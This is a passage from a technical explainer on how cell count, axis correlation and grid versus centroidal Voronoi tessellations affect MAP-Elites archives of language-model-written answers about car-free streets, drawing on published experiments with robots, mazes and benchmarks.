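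A targeted prompt can fill a cell without adding new reasons. Kim and colleagues gave models a human contributor's main argument, tone and short biography and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the supporting arguments in the human essays were unique, compared with an average of 18.4% when the same model wrote on behalf of different people. The models' supporting arguments also overlapped with the human ones no more than when the models received only the question.

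In 26 two-sided debates, model-written essays arguing opposite positions shared 12.7% of their supporting arguments, about twice the human rate of 6.5%. Answers in two cells with opposite stances can therefore be more alike than the cells' labels suggest.

Using several models is another way to fill more cells. The pooled essays had a larger budget than any single model's, but *DEI* gave one model and a team of four different models the same number of calls. The team filled 80.6% of the cells, and the single model filled 63.0%. Splitting the work among copies of one model did not help, so the extra coverage came from the differences between the models.

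The programs that teammates exchanged after each round also suggest that different models fill different cells. In the mixed team, 42% to 48% of the programs that a model received landed in cells that were empty in its own archive, compared with 9% to 35% among copies of one model. However, the paper gives only one coverage figure for models working alone, so readers cannot compare the mixed team with the best of its four members. The QD scores are also unclear, because a table lists 45.90 for the mixed team, 29.85 for the copies and 20.46 for the single model, but the copies finished highest according to a graph's caption.

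### When one axis predicts another

Many cells are rare because of the choice of axes. If opponents of car-free streets mostly write about livelihoods and supporters mostly write about the environment, stance and value emphasis are correlated, and most answers fall into a few cells. The following example uses invented shares for three stances and three values.

| | Livelihoods | Fairness | Environment |
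|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 30% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Neutral | 1.7% | 30% | 1.7% |
| Support | 1.7% | 1.7% | 30% |

Each stance and each value still accounts for a third of the answers, so neither axis looks unbalanced on its own. If the axes were independent, each cell would receive 11.1% of the answers, and 30 answers would fill an average of 97% of the grid. With the shares in the table, 30 answers fill an average of only 60%. It takes 179 answers to have a 95% chance of filling a particular off-diagonal cell, compared with 26 if the axes were independent.

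Entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, shows how much of the grid is really in use. The designer multiplies each cell's share p by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Raising e to that power gives the effective number of cells:

e^(−Σ p ln p).

The effective number of cells is 9 when all nine are equally likely, and about 4.5 for the table. Since ln 4.5 / ln 3 is about 1.4, the two axes sort the answers about as finely as 1.4 independent axes with three bins each. If stance predicted value perfectly, there would be three effective cells and one effective axis.

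A designer can estimate these shares from the first few hundred labelled answers, but the correlation may reflect the model more than it reflects people. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models to write as people with unusual combinations of traits. The models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas, on average, than towards typical ones, and the gap was widest for political personas. Those models are now old, but *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that its own system often turned a socially liberal supporter of military spending into a more consistent type. It suggests this happened because the training objective penalized contradiction and the data was dominated by people whose views are ideologically consistent. Naming a cell in the prompt may therefore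 work least well for unusual combinations of views, whose cells are the most likely to be empty.

A rare cell is worth filling if a reasonable person could hold the view it describes. Someone can strongly oppose car-free streets on environmental grounds, because closures may send traffic on longer routes and raise emissions. An archive that leaves out this coherent minority view makes the debate look more predictable than it is. Other cells contain contradictions. If the designer adds a fourth axis for the recommended policy, with four bins from closing every street to closing none, some cells will combine strong opposition with closing every street, or strong support with closing none. With six values and four tones, 48 of the 480 cells are contradictory in one of these two ways. The designer should delete them and calculate coverage from the other 432.

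Rare combinations can add up to a large share of a population. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) compared a sample of people with the full population it came from. The sample contained 11.67% of the population's 264,005 combinations of attributes, and these covered 56.35% of the people. The other 44% had combinations that were absent from the sample. The data describe people's attributes rather than their opinions, but they are a reason not to delete every rare cell to save money.

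Targeted prompts also reduce the number of answers needed to fill a rare cell. In the example, filling one particular rare cell takes 60 untargeted answers on average, but only two targeted ones if half of those fall in the intended cell. With so few answers needed, most coherent cells are worth an attempt, and a public comment from someone who holds the view is a good reason to keep trying. If most of the rare cells are contradictions, the designer should replace the second axis with one that divides both supporters and opponents.

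### Why scores from different grids do not compare

An empty cell lowers coverage more in a coarse grid than in a fine one. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note that the space can be divided arbitrarily, so coverage depends on the designer's choice of grid. When the same answers are sorted again into a finer grid, coverage never rises and the QD score never falls. This can fail when the search runs on the finer grid, because the grid determines which answers survive to become parents.

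*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) tested three search algorithms on an optimization benchmark with 10,000 cells and again with 250,000. With the finer grid, coverage rose for standard MAP-Elites and for CMA-ME, a variant that adapts its mutations during the search, but fell for a third algorithm, which mutates solutions along lines between elites. CMA-ME restarts when it stops improving the archive, and it restarted too often in the coarse grid because many new solutions landed in the same cells. So when coverage changes with the number of cells, the cause can be the search, the way coverage is measured, or both.

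Dividing the QD score by its maximum puts archives on the same scale but does not make them comparable. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the search that rewrote poems without a named target scored 130 out of 250, and the search for sorting programs scored 47 out of 90. Both come to 52%, although the poetry grid has 25 cells and the sorting grid has nine, three of which are empty.

Scoring every archive on the same grid makes the comparison fairer. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does this for search methods that have no grid, by sorting their solutions into a predefined one before calculating coverage and QD score. Bradley and colleagues likewise used the two-axis grid to score story searches that had only one axis. But if the designer re-sorts only the elites, an archive of 120 answers can fill at most 5% of a 2,400-cell grid, however varied its discarded answers were. To compare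 resolutions, the designer should keep all 2,000 rated answers from each search and sort them into the same grid. The judge may have to rate them again, because a label on a five-level scale does not show where an answer belongs on a 20-level scale.

Some measures don't use cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports coverage on a fixed set of 512 or 1,024 cells alongside the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct solutions from the similarity of every pair. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) replaces the QD score with one in which each solution gets credit for the space around it, and better solutions get more. As the area credited to each solution shrinks, the result approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor. The designer still has to choose the size of that area, which amounts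 to choosing a resolution.

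## Selection pressure and the size of a cell

A filled cell can still hold a poor answer. The quality of the elites depends on selection pressure, which can come from competition for each cell and from the choice of parents. The number of cells affects both.

The standard algorithm picks parents uniformly from the elites, so only the contests within cells favor better answers. With more cells, each elite is also picked less often. In a full archive of 120 cells, an elite becomes a parent about eight times in the next 1,000 answers. The 2,400-cell version of the car-free streets archive would have about 1,360 filled cells after 2,000 evenly spread answers. Each elite would then become a parent less than once, on average, in the next 1,000 answers, and the program may never build on its best answer.

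### From one cell to a cell for every answer

Bossek and Sudholt point out that MAP-Elites with a single cell becomes the (1+1) EA, a hill climber that stores one solution and replaces it with any variation that is at least as good. Every new answer about car-free streets would be a rewrite of the best one so far. The reader would get one polished answer, on whichever side the judge happened to score highest.

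Hill climbing is fast when each small improvement leads to the next. A hill climber, which has only one cell, needs on the order of n log n steps to find the string of n digits with the most ones, while filling an archive with n + 1 cells takes on the order of n² log n. But the hill climber can take exponential time on some other functions with a single peak, even though adding ones always leads towards that peak. This can happen when its mutations are large enough that they often add some ones and remove others, and it accepts too many steps backwards. The archive with n + 1 cells still finishes in about n² log n steps, because it stores each advance in its own cell, where a backward step cannot overwrite it.

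At the other extreme, every answer has its own cell. No two answers compete, so there is no selection. The program discards nothing and picks parents at random from everything the model has written. A designer who spreads 2,000 answers over a million cells comes close to this and ends up with little more than a labelled list of drafts.

### The best of m answers

A simple model shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose that each answer's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that m answers land in a cell. They divide the range into m + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the best answer sits one gap below the top. Its average quality is therefore

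m/(m + 1).

One answer averages 0.5, the best of two averages 0.67, and the best of nine averages 0.9. After that, gains are slow, and it takes 99 answers for the best to average 0.99.

The number of answers varies from cell to cell, and a filled cell has at least one. If λ is the average number of answers per cell and they arrive evenly, the elites in the filled cells average about

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

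The table applies this to 2,000 answers about car-free streets. Empty cells count as zero in the last column, so its values are the QD score divided by the number of cells.

| Cells | Answers per cell | Average elite | Elites that never met a rival | QD score per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16.7 | 0.94 | almost none | 0.94 |
| 480 | 4.2 | 0.78 | 7% | 0.76 |
| 600 | 3.3 | 0.74 | 12% | 0.71 |
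| 2,400 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 64% | 0.32 |

In the largest archive, the average elite is barely better than the average draft. About three answers per cell are enough for 95% coverage, but the average elite then scores only 0.72. Raising that score to 0.9 takes ten answers per cell, so 2,000 answers could support 200 cells. With six values and four tones, that allows at most eight stance levels, even if the answers are spread evenly across the cells.

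The best of m answers outranks, on average, m/(m + 1) of the answers the model would write for that cell, even if some quality levels are more likely than others. How much a reader gains depends on how much those answers vary in quality. If nearly all of them would score 7 or 8 out of 10, an elite that outranks 72% of them may read much like one that outranks 94%.

The uneven spread of answers across cells matters more. If a fifth of the 120 cells receive four fifths of the answers, the elites in those cells average 0.985 and the elites in the rest average 0.78. The less-filled cells hold views that the model seldom writes, so an archive may represent an unusual position with a weaker case than it deserves. Naming those cells in the prompt would bring them more competing answers, as would making bins narrower where answers are common and wider where they are rare.

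The model also treats the judge as perfect. If true quality and the judge's ratings are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, picking the top-rated answer gives only 70% of the gain from picking the best one.

The model's largest omission is that search builds on earlier answers. In the model each answer is a fresh draw, whereas MAP-Elites writes each new answer by rewriting an elite, and some of the elite's quality may carry over. Suppose a rewrite scores, on average, halfway between its parent and 0.5. Parents from the 120-cell archive then produce answers averaging 0.72, and parents from the 2,400-cell archive produce answers averaging 0.53, so the coarse archive's advantage compounds as the search continues.

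### Experiments that changed the number of cells

The best evidence for this compounding comes from staff timetables. In *Using MAP-Elites to support policy making around Workforce Scheduling and Routing*, Urquhart, Hart and Hutcheson planned visits to clients in London and measured quality by total distance travelled. Their four axes were emissions, staff cost, travel cost and the share of employees travelling by car. They gave every axis the same number of bins, from 5 to 50, so the archives ranged from 625 to 6.25 million cells. They ran each of ten problems ten times per setting, with 5 million evaluations per run.

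Moving from 5 bins to 50 made the average stored schedule 30% to 53% longer and the best one 46% to 62% longer. (The paper reports a loss of 32% to 38% for the best schedules because it divides by the longer distance.) Weaker competition within cells cannot by itself explain why the best schedules got longer. The best solution a search finds wins its cell in any grid, so if schedules were independent draws, the number of cells would not affect it. The loss must come from which schedules the search used as parents. In one problem with 110 visits, the archive held an average of 54 schedules with 5 bins and 112,549 with 50. By the end of the run, each schedule was about 2,000 times less likely to be the next parent with 50 bins than with 5.

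The finer archives had an advantage at the ends of one axis. In all eight problems for which Urquhart and colleagues tabulate emissions, the lowest emissions value was 11% to 27% lower with 50 bins than with 5, although they write that low values mostly came from small numbers of bins. This is probably because a wide low-emission bin keeps the shortest schedule in it and discards a cleaner one with a longer route. Similarly, a single wide bin for opposition to car-free streets might keep a fluent, moderate answer and lose the most uncompromising one.

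In *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, Samuelsen and Glette (2018) used grids closer in size to an archive of answers. They evolved gaits for four simulated robots and sorted the gaits by turning rate and forward speed. They compared grids of 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 cells over the same range of behaviour, with 20,000 evaluations per run and 12 runs for each combination of settings. They counted one run as better than another if it did at least as well on both coverage and average quality, and better on one of them.

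Coarser grids performed better. Runs with 25 cells beat runs with 81 cells 26 percentage points more often than they lost to them. The margin was 17 points for 25 cells over 49, and 15 points for 49 over 81. Many pairs had no winner, and on one robot the 25-cell grid had especially poor coverage. Part of the advantage comes from the measures themselves, because the same solutions fill a larger share of a coarse grid. Mutation size mattered more, with a margin of up to 39 points between settings. For text, the nearest equivalent is how different the prompt requires the new answer to be from the old one, and a designer should probably test that before adjusting the bins.

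*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023) has the widest comparison, testing four algorithms at 25 resolutions. The tasks were a simulated robot arm and three versions of a mathematical benchmark called linear projection, and every solution was a list of 100 numbers. Standard MAP-Elites and its line-mutation variant, MAP-Elites (line), did worse as the number of cells increased, while CMA-ME did worse as it decreased. The paper's own method, CMA-MAE, did about equally well at all resolutions.

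Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the decline of MAP-Elites to the larger number of elites to mutate, which fits the timetable results. However, their performance measure, the QD score divided by the number of cells, depends on resolution, although they call it invariant. In the best-of-m model, it falls from 0.94 to 0.32 as the number of cells rises from 120 to 2,400, with the same 2,000 answers. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if the search had not changed. The result for CMA-ME is more convincing, because sorting the same solutions into fewer, larger cells cannot lower this score, yet CMA-ME's score fell. They attribute this fall to a coarse archive changing too quickly for the algorithm to adapt.

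In *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, by contrast, the coarser grid limited even standard MAP-Elites. That experiment used the linear projection benchmark with 1,000 numbers per solution instead of 100, and ran for 10,000 iterations per run. The last two columns below show the average quality of the elites out of 100, calculated by dividing the QD score by coverage.

| Method | Coverage, 10,000 cells | Coverage, 250,000 cells | Average elite, 10,000 cells | Average elite, 250,000 cells |
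|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.2% | 2.9% | 89 | 83 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 14.3% | 5.8% | 85 | 85 |
| CMA-ME | 1.2% | 7.7% | 89 | 88 |

MAP-Elites filled about 120 cells of the coarse grid and more than 7,000 of the fine one. The fine grid had 25 times as many cells, but its elites were only slightly worse. The benchmark has heavy distortion, meaning that many different solutions land in a small region of the grid. In the coarse grid, most mutations stayed in their parent's cell, where the program kept them only if they scored higher. In the fine grid, a mutation that moved only a little could land in a different cell, and the search could continue from there.

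A later test by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, with one run at each of ten resolutions, is consistent with this. MAP-Elites improved with more cells on the 1,000-number benchmark, whereas it had got worse on the 100-number version. So more cells help when variations seldom leave their parent's cell. They hurt when variations already reach other cells easily, because the extra elites then only reduce how often each elite is chosen as a parent. A language model that can reverse an answer's stance in one rewrite is more like the second case.

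### The case for coarse cells and the reply

The argument for coarse cells runs as follows.

1. With a fixed budget, more cells mean fewer answers in each.
2. An elite that has beaten more rivals is usually a better answer.
3. Better elites make better parents.
4. Answers that share a coarse cell are close substitutes for the reader.
5. A coarse archive therefore gives the reader better answers at little cost in variety.

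For a given number of answers, fewer cells means more rivals for each cell. More rivals should produce better winners as long as the judge rewards what readers value, but strong competition also favours answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* describes a case in which an AI model called CLIP scored images by how well they matched a text description. In most of the runs that searched for pictures of Beyoncé, CLIP gave poor images high scores, and these replaced good ones in the archive. A persuasive but misleading answer could win its cell in the same way, and this becomes more likely as more rewrites compete.

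A measure of quality not used in the search can reveal this. *DEI* tests its finished programs against a fixed set of human-written programs. For an archive of opinions, a different judge or a few human readers could rate a sample of the elites.

It is uncertain whether better elites make better parents for text. A mutated timetable keeps most of its parent's visits in the same order, so it also keeps most of the parent's strengths. A capable language model may write as good an answer from a clumsy draft as from a polished one, because much of the quality comes from the model. The designer can check this in the first few hundred answers by comparing each parent's score with its offspring's. If the two are unrelated, the best-of-m model is roughly correct, and weak parents are no reason to avoid small cells.

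Whether neighbours are close substitutes depends on which bins the designer merges. Two measured, mildly supportive answers about access may well be interchangeable, but an answer in favour of closing one street is no substitute for one in favour of closing them all, even if both count as support.

Defenders of small cells reply that the best future answer may develop from a weaker answer rather than from the current best, and that a large cell is more likely to discard the weaker one. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* proves that such losses can be severe. It compares MAP-Elites with an algorithm that stores the same number of solutions, picks parents at random in the same way and uses the same mutations. The only difference is that the second algorithm compares each new solution with the worst one in the whole store, while MAP-Elites compares it with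 the occupant of its own cell.

One of the problems is to choose a limited number of items when each addition brings diminishing returns. MAP-Elites sorts solutions by how many items they contain, and in polynomial time it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. On some instances, the rival algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half. Small selections score poorly against larger ones, but the search reaches the best large selections by adding to small ones. MAP-Elites keeps the small ones because each size has its own cell.

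This proves that competition within cells can be essential, but not that smaller cells are always better. The instances are worst cases, and the axis matches how a good solution is built, one item at a time. It is much less clear that a good answer about car-free streets is built by moving step by step along the stance axis.

Suppose a clumsy answer that mildly opposes the closures is the first to mention permits for disabled drivers, and it scores 5. If all opposing answers share one bin, a fluent attack on the whole scheme that scores 7 may replace it, and the idea disappears before anyone develops it. Separate bins for weak and strong opposition would preserve the clumsy answer. But finer stance bins would not help if the fluent answer were also mildly opposed and had the same value and tone. Small cells protect an intermediate answer only if it differs from higher-scoring answers along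 an axis, and in an argument the valuable novelty is often a new reason, which none of the three axes records.

### What carries over to text

CMA-MAE would be attractive if it made the choice of resolution unimportant. It keeps a separate acceptance threshold for each cell, which rises more slowly than the score of the best solution there. When a solution scoring f beats the threshold t, the new threshold is

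(1 − α)t + αf,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If α is 0.5 and five solutions scoring 100 land in the same cell one after another, their improvements over the threshold are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. In CMA-ME they would be 100 and then four zeros, so that algorithm would leave a promising region almost at once. On one version of the 100-number benchmark, any α from 0.001 to 0.1 gave a normalized QD score above 60, compared with 37 for α = 1 and 6 for α = 0.

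A finer grid gives each cell fewer visits, so α has to be larger for the thresholds to rise equally fast. If the number of cells grows by a factor r, the new α is 1 − (1 − α)^r. Going from 100×100 to 200×200 cells gives r = 4 and raises an α of 0.01 to 0.0394. The derivation assumes that solutions spread evenly over the cells and all have the same quality. On the heavily distorted 1,000-number benchmark, performance collapsed in grids coarser than 200×200, because whole batches of solutions fell into one cell and the algorithm could not detect which way it was moving.

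CMA-MAE cannot be applied to text as it stands. It draws batches of solutions from a bell-shaped distribution over their parameters, then shifts that distribution towards the solutions that most exceed their thresholds. A paragraph about car-free streets has no such parameters. The prompt embeddings that Guo and colleagues evolve could in principle take their place, but the method must also keep a square table with a row and a column for every number in a solution. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left CMA-MAE out of an image task with 9,216 numbers per solution because processing the table took too much computation. Their other experiments ran for 10,000 iterations with batches of 36, so they needed at least 360,000 evaluations, or 180 times the budget of 2,000 answers.

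The threshold rule itself requires only scores. With α at 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, an answer scoring 8 would set its cell's threshold to 4. A different answer scoring 6 could then replace it as a potential parent, raising the threshold to 5. The designer would keep the answer scoring 8 separately for the reader, much as Fontaine and Nikolaidis kept the best solution in each cell for their comparisons. This might preserve some stepping stones in a coarse archive. But their evidence of robustness comes from combining the threshold with numerical adaptation, so it does not show that the threshold alone would make a text archive insensitive to resolution.

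A simpler option is for the program to pick two elites at random and use the better one as the parent. In the best-of-m model, this raises the average quality of a parent in the 2,400-cell archive from 0.57 to 0.73. But the program then chooses weak elites less often, including those next to empty cells, so the designer may want to reserve some of the budget for prompts that name missing cells.

The designer can also use one grid for the search and another for the reader. Text takes little storage, so the program can keep every rated answer, including those that aren't the best in their cells. It might pick parents from a grid with 20 stance levels and, when the search ends, merge these into five and show the best of all the answers in each of the 120 larger cells. The merging needs no further model calls. In the best-of-m model, the displayed elites average 0.94, the same as if the search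 had used 120 cells from the start. If better parents do produce better answers, searching with 480 cells would lose some of that quality, but choosing the better of two elites as the parent could recover it.

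## Fixed grids and centroidal Voronoi tessellations compared

A grid's number of cells is the product of the numbers of bins on its axes, so a designer can change it only in steps. With six values and four tones, the archive on car-free streets can have 96, 120 or 144 cells, but not 130. With a centroidal Voronoi tessellation, or CVT, the designer can pick any number of cells, and a program spreads them over the space the axes define.

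### Building the cells

A Voronoi tessellation divides a space into regions around a set of points called centres. Each region contains every position nearer to its centre than to any other centre. If every child in a town goes to the nearest school, the catchment areas form a Voronoi tessellation. A tessellation is centroidal if each centre is also the average position, or centre of mass, of its region.

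Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites*, introduced a version of MAP-Elites whose cells come from a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT). The program approximates a CVT with k cells before the search begins.

1. Scatter a large number of sample points over the space and choose k random positions as the first centres.
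2. Assign each sample point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its sample points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

This is k-means clustering, a standard way to sort data into groups, applied to artificial points that cover the space. The search hardly changes. The program measures the distance from a new answer to every centre, and the answer competes for the nearest centre's cell.

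Suppose an archive has two cells and two axes, stance and urgency. The judge rates stance from 0 (total opposition to car-free streets) to 10 (total support), and urgency from 0 to 10. There are six sample points, with stances of 1, 5 and 9, each at urgencies of 2 and 8. The first centres, written as (stance, urgency), are (1, 2) and (5, 2). The two points with a stance of 1 are nearest to the first centre, and the other four are nearest to the second, so the centres move to (1, 5) and (7, 5). A second pass changes nothing, so the procedure stops, with the boundary at a stance of 4. A new answer with a stance of 6 and an urgency of 9 has a squared distance of 5² + 4² = 41 from the first centre and 1² + 4² = 17 from the second, so it goes into the second cell.

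If the first centres are at (1, 2) and (1, 8) instead, each is assigned the three points that share its urgency. The centres move to (5, 2) and (5, 8), and the boundary between their cells now splits the urgency axis, so an urgent attack on car-free streets and an urgent defence of them would compete for the same cell. Steps 2 and 3 never increase the total squared distance between the sample points and their centres. By that measure this result is better, with a total of 64 compared with 70 for the cells that separate the two sides.

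An archive with dozens of centres would divide both axes, but the resulting cells still depend on where the centres start. Telsang and Djouadi (2022), in *Computation of Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations in High Dimensional spaces*, explain that a single axis has only one CVT for a given number of cells if the points are spread evenly or in a bell shape. With more axes there can be several, and they draw four for a rectangle with six centres. A designer who wants to compare archives should therefore save the centres and reuse them.

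The cells of a CVT also depend on the units of each axis. If the judge rated urgency from 0 to 1 and stance from 0 to 10, differences in urgency would barely affect the distances, and if there were few cells, they would line up along the stance axis. How finely a CVT divides an axis depends on that axis's length relative to the others, so a designer who wants finer divisions of stance has to stretch that axis, whereas in a grid the designer sets the divisions directly.

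### The maze experiment

Vassiliades and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network steers the robot from the bottom of a square arena towards a goal in the middle. The network's quality is the smallest distance the robot gets from the goal. The axes are the robot's coordinates at points along its path. Recording only the final position gives two axes, recording five positions gives ten, and recording ten gives 20.

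Each setting had 30 runs of 200,000 evaluations. The CVT always had 5,000 cells. The grid had 71 bins per axis when there were two axes, three bins per axis when there were ten, and two bins per axis when there were 20. Multiplying the median coverage by the number of cells gives the approximate number of stored solutions.

| Axes | Grid cells | Grid coverage | Solutions stored in grid | CVT coverage | Solutions stored in CVT |
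|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 3,600 | 73% | 3,700 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 5,300 | 46% | 2,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 5,200 | 40% | 2,000 |

The grid's coverage fell sharply as the number of axes grew, while the CVT's held up fairly well. But the grid stored more solutions with 20 axes than with two, and more than twice as many as the CVT did. Its coverage fell because it had 208 times as many cells with 20 axes as with two. Even if each of the 200,000 evaluations had landed in a different cell, they would have filled only 19% of the 20-axis grid.

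A larger collection is not necessarily more varied. In the 20-axis grid, each recorded position falls in one of four quarters of the arena, so two nearly identical paths occupy different cells if any of their corresponding positions fall on opposite sides of a midline. Vassiliades and colleagues measured how evenly the solutions were spread by dividing the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the largest such distance. With 20 axes, the CVT scored 0.40 and the grid 0.29.

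They also tested whether the archives held useful alternatives. They blocked passages to create 16 new mazes, each with only one open route to the goal, and reran the stored controllers. For both kinds of archive, the median best controller came within 10 units of the goal in every maze. The arena is 1,000 units wide and the robot's radius is 10, so both methods had found controllers for all 16 routes.

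In the CVT, 3% of stored controllers came within 20 units of the goal, compared with 2% in the 20-axis grid. But the grid stored more controllers, so roughly 100 of them came this close, compared with roughly 60 in the CVT. Someone picking a controller at random would do better with the CVT, but someone who can test them all would find more good ones in the grid.

The CVT also had an advantage unrelated to the shape of its cells. Vassiliades and colleagues generated sample paths that respected the robot's top speed, because a path made of random positions would require the robot to jump across the arena in one step. The CVT's centres therefore represented journeys that the robot might plausibly make, while the grid, which was built without this information, included cells for impossible journeys.

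### The walking robot

The second experiment showed a real difference in quality. It used a simulated six-legged robot with 36 parameters controlling its gait, and measured quality as the distance the robot walked in five seconds. The program sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground when there were six axes, and by some of the control parameters when there were 12 or 24. The CVT always had 10,000 cells. Vassiliades and colleagues gave each of 20 runs about 15 million evaluations, then removed one leg at a time to see whether the archive contained a gait that still worked.

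| Axes | Grid cells | Evaluations per grid cell | Fastest gait, grid (m/s) | Fastest gait, CVT (m/s) | One leg missing, grid (m/s) | One leg missing, CVT (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 961 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 28 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

With 12 axes, the fastest gait in the CVT was more than twice as fast as the fastest in the grid. Both archives used the same axes, so the choice of axes cannot explain the difference. The CVT also worked with all 36 parameters as axes, and its fastest gait still reached 0.44 m/s.

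With six axes, the two methods found equally fast gaits, and the grid's archive was somewhat better as a whole. When the robot had lost a leg, 21.3% of the grid's gaits still reached 0.2 m/s, compared with 13.3% of the CVT's. Vassiliades and colleagues suggest that the grid did better because it had about 1.5 times as many cells, and that the CVT would do better with a better-chosen number of cells.

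### Shape or number of cells

The 12-axis comparison varied both the shape and the number of cells. The grid used boxes while the CVT used irregular regions, and the grid had 53 times as many cells. Vassiliades and colleagues attribute the CVT's success mainly to its smaller number of cells, which raises selection pressure.

Separating the two explanations would have required a 12-axis grid with about as many cells as the CVT. Two bins per axis give 2¹² = 4,096 cells. Three bins on two axes and two on the other ten give 9,216, close to the CVT's 10,000. The paper reports neither grid. The maze experiment could have had a similar control with ten axes, because three bins on four axes and two on the other six give 5,184 cells.

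Telsang and Djouadi prove that a grid can itself be a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT). They construct a one-dimensional CVT on each axis and combine the centres in every possible way.

- Squared distances add up across axes. The nearest combined centre is therefore the one whose coordinate is nearest on every axis, and the regions are boxes.
- If the axes are independent, a point's position on one axis says nothing about its position on the others. The average position within a box is then the combination of the averages within its intervals, so every centre is at its region's centre of mass.

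When points are spread evenly over the space, a one-dimensional CVT divides an axis into equal bins, and combining these bins gives an ordinary grid. In one of their examples, 12 axes with two centres each give 4,096 regions. Because such a grid is itself a CVT, a walking-robot experiment that included a grid of that size would have compared two CVTs.

The proof does not show that a grid is the best CVT. In a large, evenly filled plane, the best arrangement is a honeycomb, whose mean squared distance from point to centre is about 4% lower than that of squares with the same area. In three dimensions, the best known shape reduces this distance by about 6% compared with cubes. These differences matter little to a designer who already has to guess how far apart two tones are.

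Independence between axes is the condition that an archive of opinions is most likely to break. If stance predicts value emphasis, a CVT fitted to typical answers would put most of its cells where those answers lie, whereas a grid keeps a cell for every combination of the two. However, the CVT would then have few cells for rare but coherent views, such as the environmental case against car-free streets.

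The fairest published comparison used two axes and equal numbers of cells. *A comparison of illumination algorithms in unbounded spaces* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) tested a 71×71 grid and a CVT of 5,041 cells on the maze task. It sorted a typical archive from each method into the same 32×32 grid and added up the distances to the goal, so a lower total is better. It also tested versions that adjust the outer limits of the space to fit the solutions found so far.

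| Limits of the space | Grid | CVT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 129,494 | 119,169 |
| Adjusted during the search | 83,770 | 94,493 |

The CVT has a lower total than the grid when the limits are fixed, but a higher one when they are adjusted. The totals are hard to interpret because empty cells add nothing to the sum, so an archive with gaps can look better than a full one. Still, the totals show no consistent advantage for either shape, and adjusting the limits changed them more than switching shapes did.

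Together, the experiments suggest that most of the CVT's advantage comes from the number of cells, although nobody has measured the share due to cell count. The case for the CVT is strongest with 24 axes. Dividing each axis into only two bins makes almost 17 million cells, so a grid of about 10,000 cells would have to ignore at least 11 of the axes. A CVT can use all 24 to place a solution. An archive of answers with two to four axes does not have this problem.

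### What happens when k changes

Vassiliades and colleagues also varied the number of cells in the CVT, which is a more direct test because the construction method stays the same. In the walking-robot task, with six axes, they tried 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cells. The fastest gait for the undamaged robot was about equally fast with 10 to 10,000 cells and significantly slower with 100,000, so a CVT can also have too many cells. A shortage of solutions to fill the cells is unlikely to be the reason, because the budget even then allowed 150 evaluations per cell. The program probably spread its choice of parents over too many elites.

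There may also have been too few samples. The paper lists 100,000 sample points for the walking-robot experiments, or ten for each of 10,000 centres. If the largest archive used the same number, it had one sample point per centre and almost nothing to average, so the result would be a random Voronoi tessellation with no guarantee of well-spread cells.

After the robot lost a leg, the archive with 10,000 cells contained the best replacement gait, and the one with ten cells did worst. Smaller archives had a higher share of gaits that were fast on an intact robot. Some of the extra variety in the larger archives was therefore useful only after conditions changed.

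These results also cast doubt on the suggested reason for the grid's better archive with six axes, which is that it had more cells (15,625 against 10,000). For damaged robots, overall archive quality did not differ significantly across sizes from 10 to 10,000 cells, and it was worst with 100,000. The extra cells therefore seem unlikely to have raised the share of good gaits from 13.3% to 21.3%. Perhaps the grid's boxes suited this task better, or the CVT suffered from having only ten sample points per centre.

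In the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues tried 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 cells. The best controller improved with more cells, but the results for 500 and 5,000 cells did not differ significantly. The share of controllers that came within 100 units of the goal was highest with 50 cells.

| Task | Cells tested | Best single solution | Share of good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 to 5,000 | Worst with 5; no significant difference between 500 and 5,000 | Higher with 50 than with 500 or 5,000 |
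| Undamaged robot | 10 to 100,000 | Similar from 10 to 10,000; slower with 100,000 | Higher in smaller archives |
| Robot missing a leg | 10 to 100,000 | Best with 10,000; worst with 10 | Similar from 10 to 10,000; worst with 100,000 |

The best k therefore depends on how people will use the archive. A damaged robot needs only one gait that works, so a large archive is useful even if most of it is mediocre. Someone reading about car-free streets may open any cell, and a weak answer there misrepresents the view it stands for. This favours fewer cells than the robot experiments suggest.

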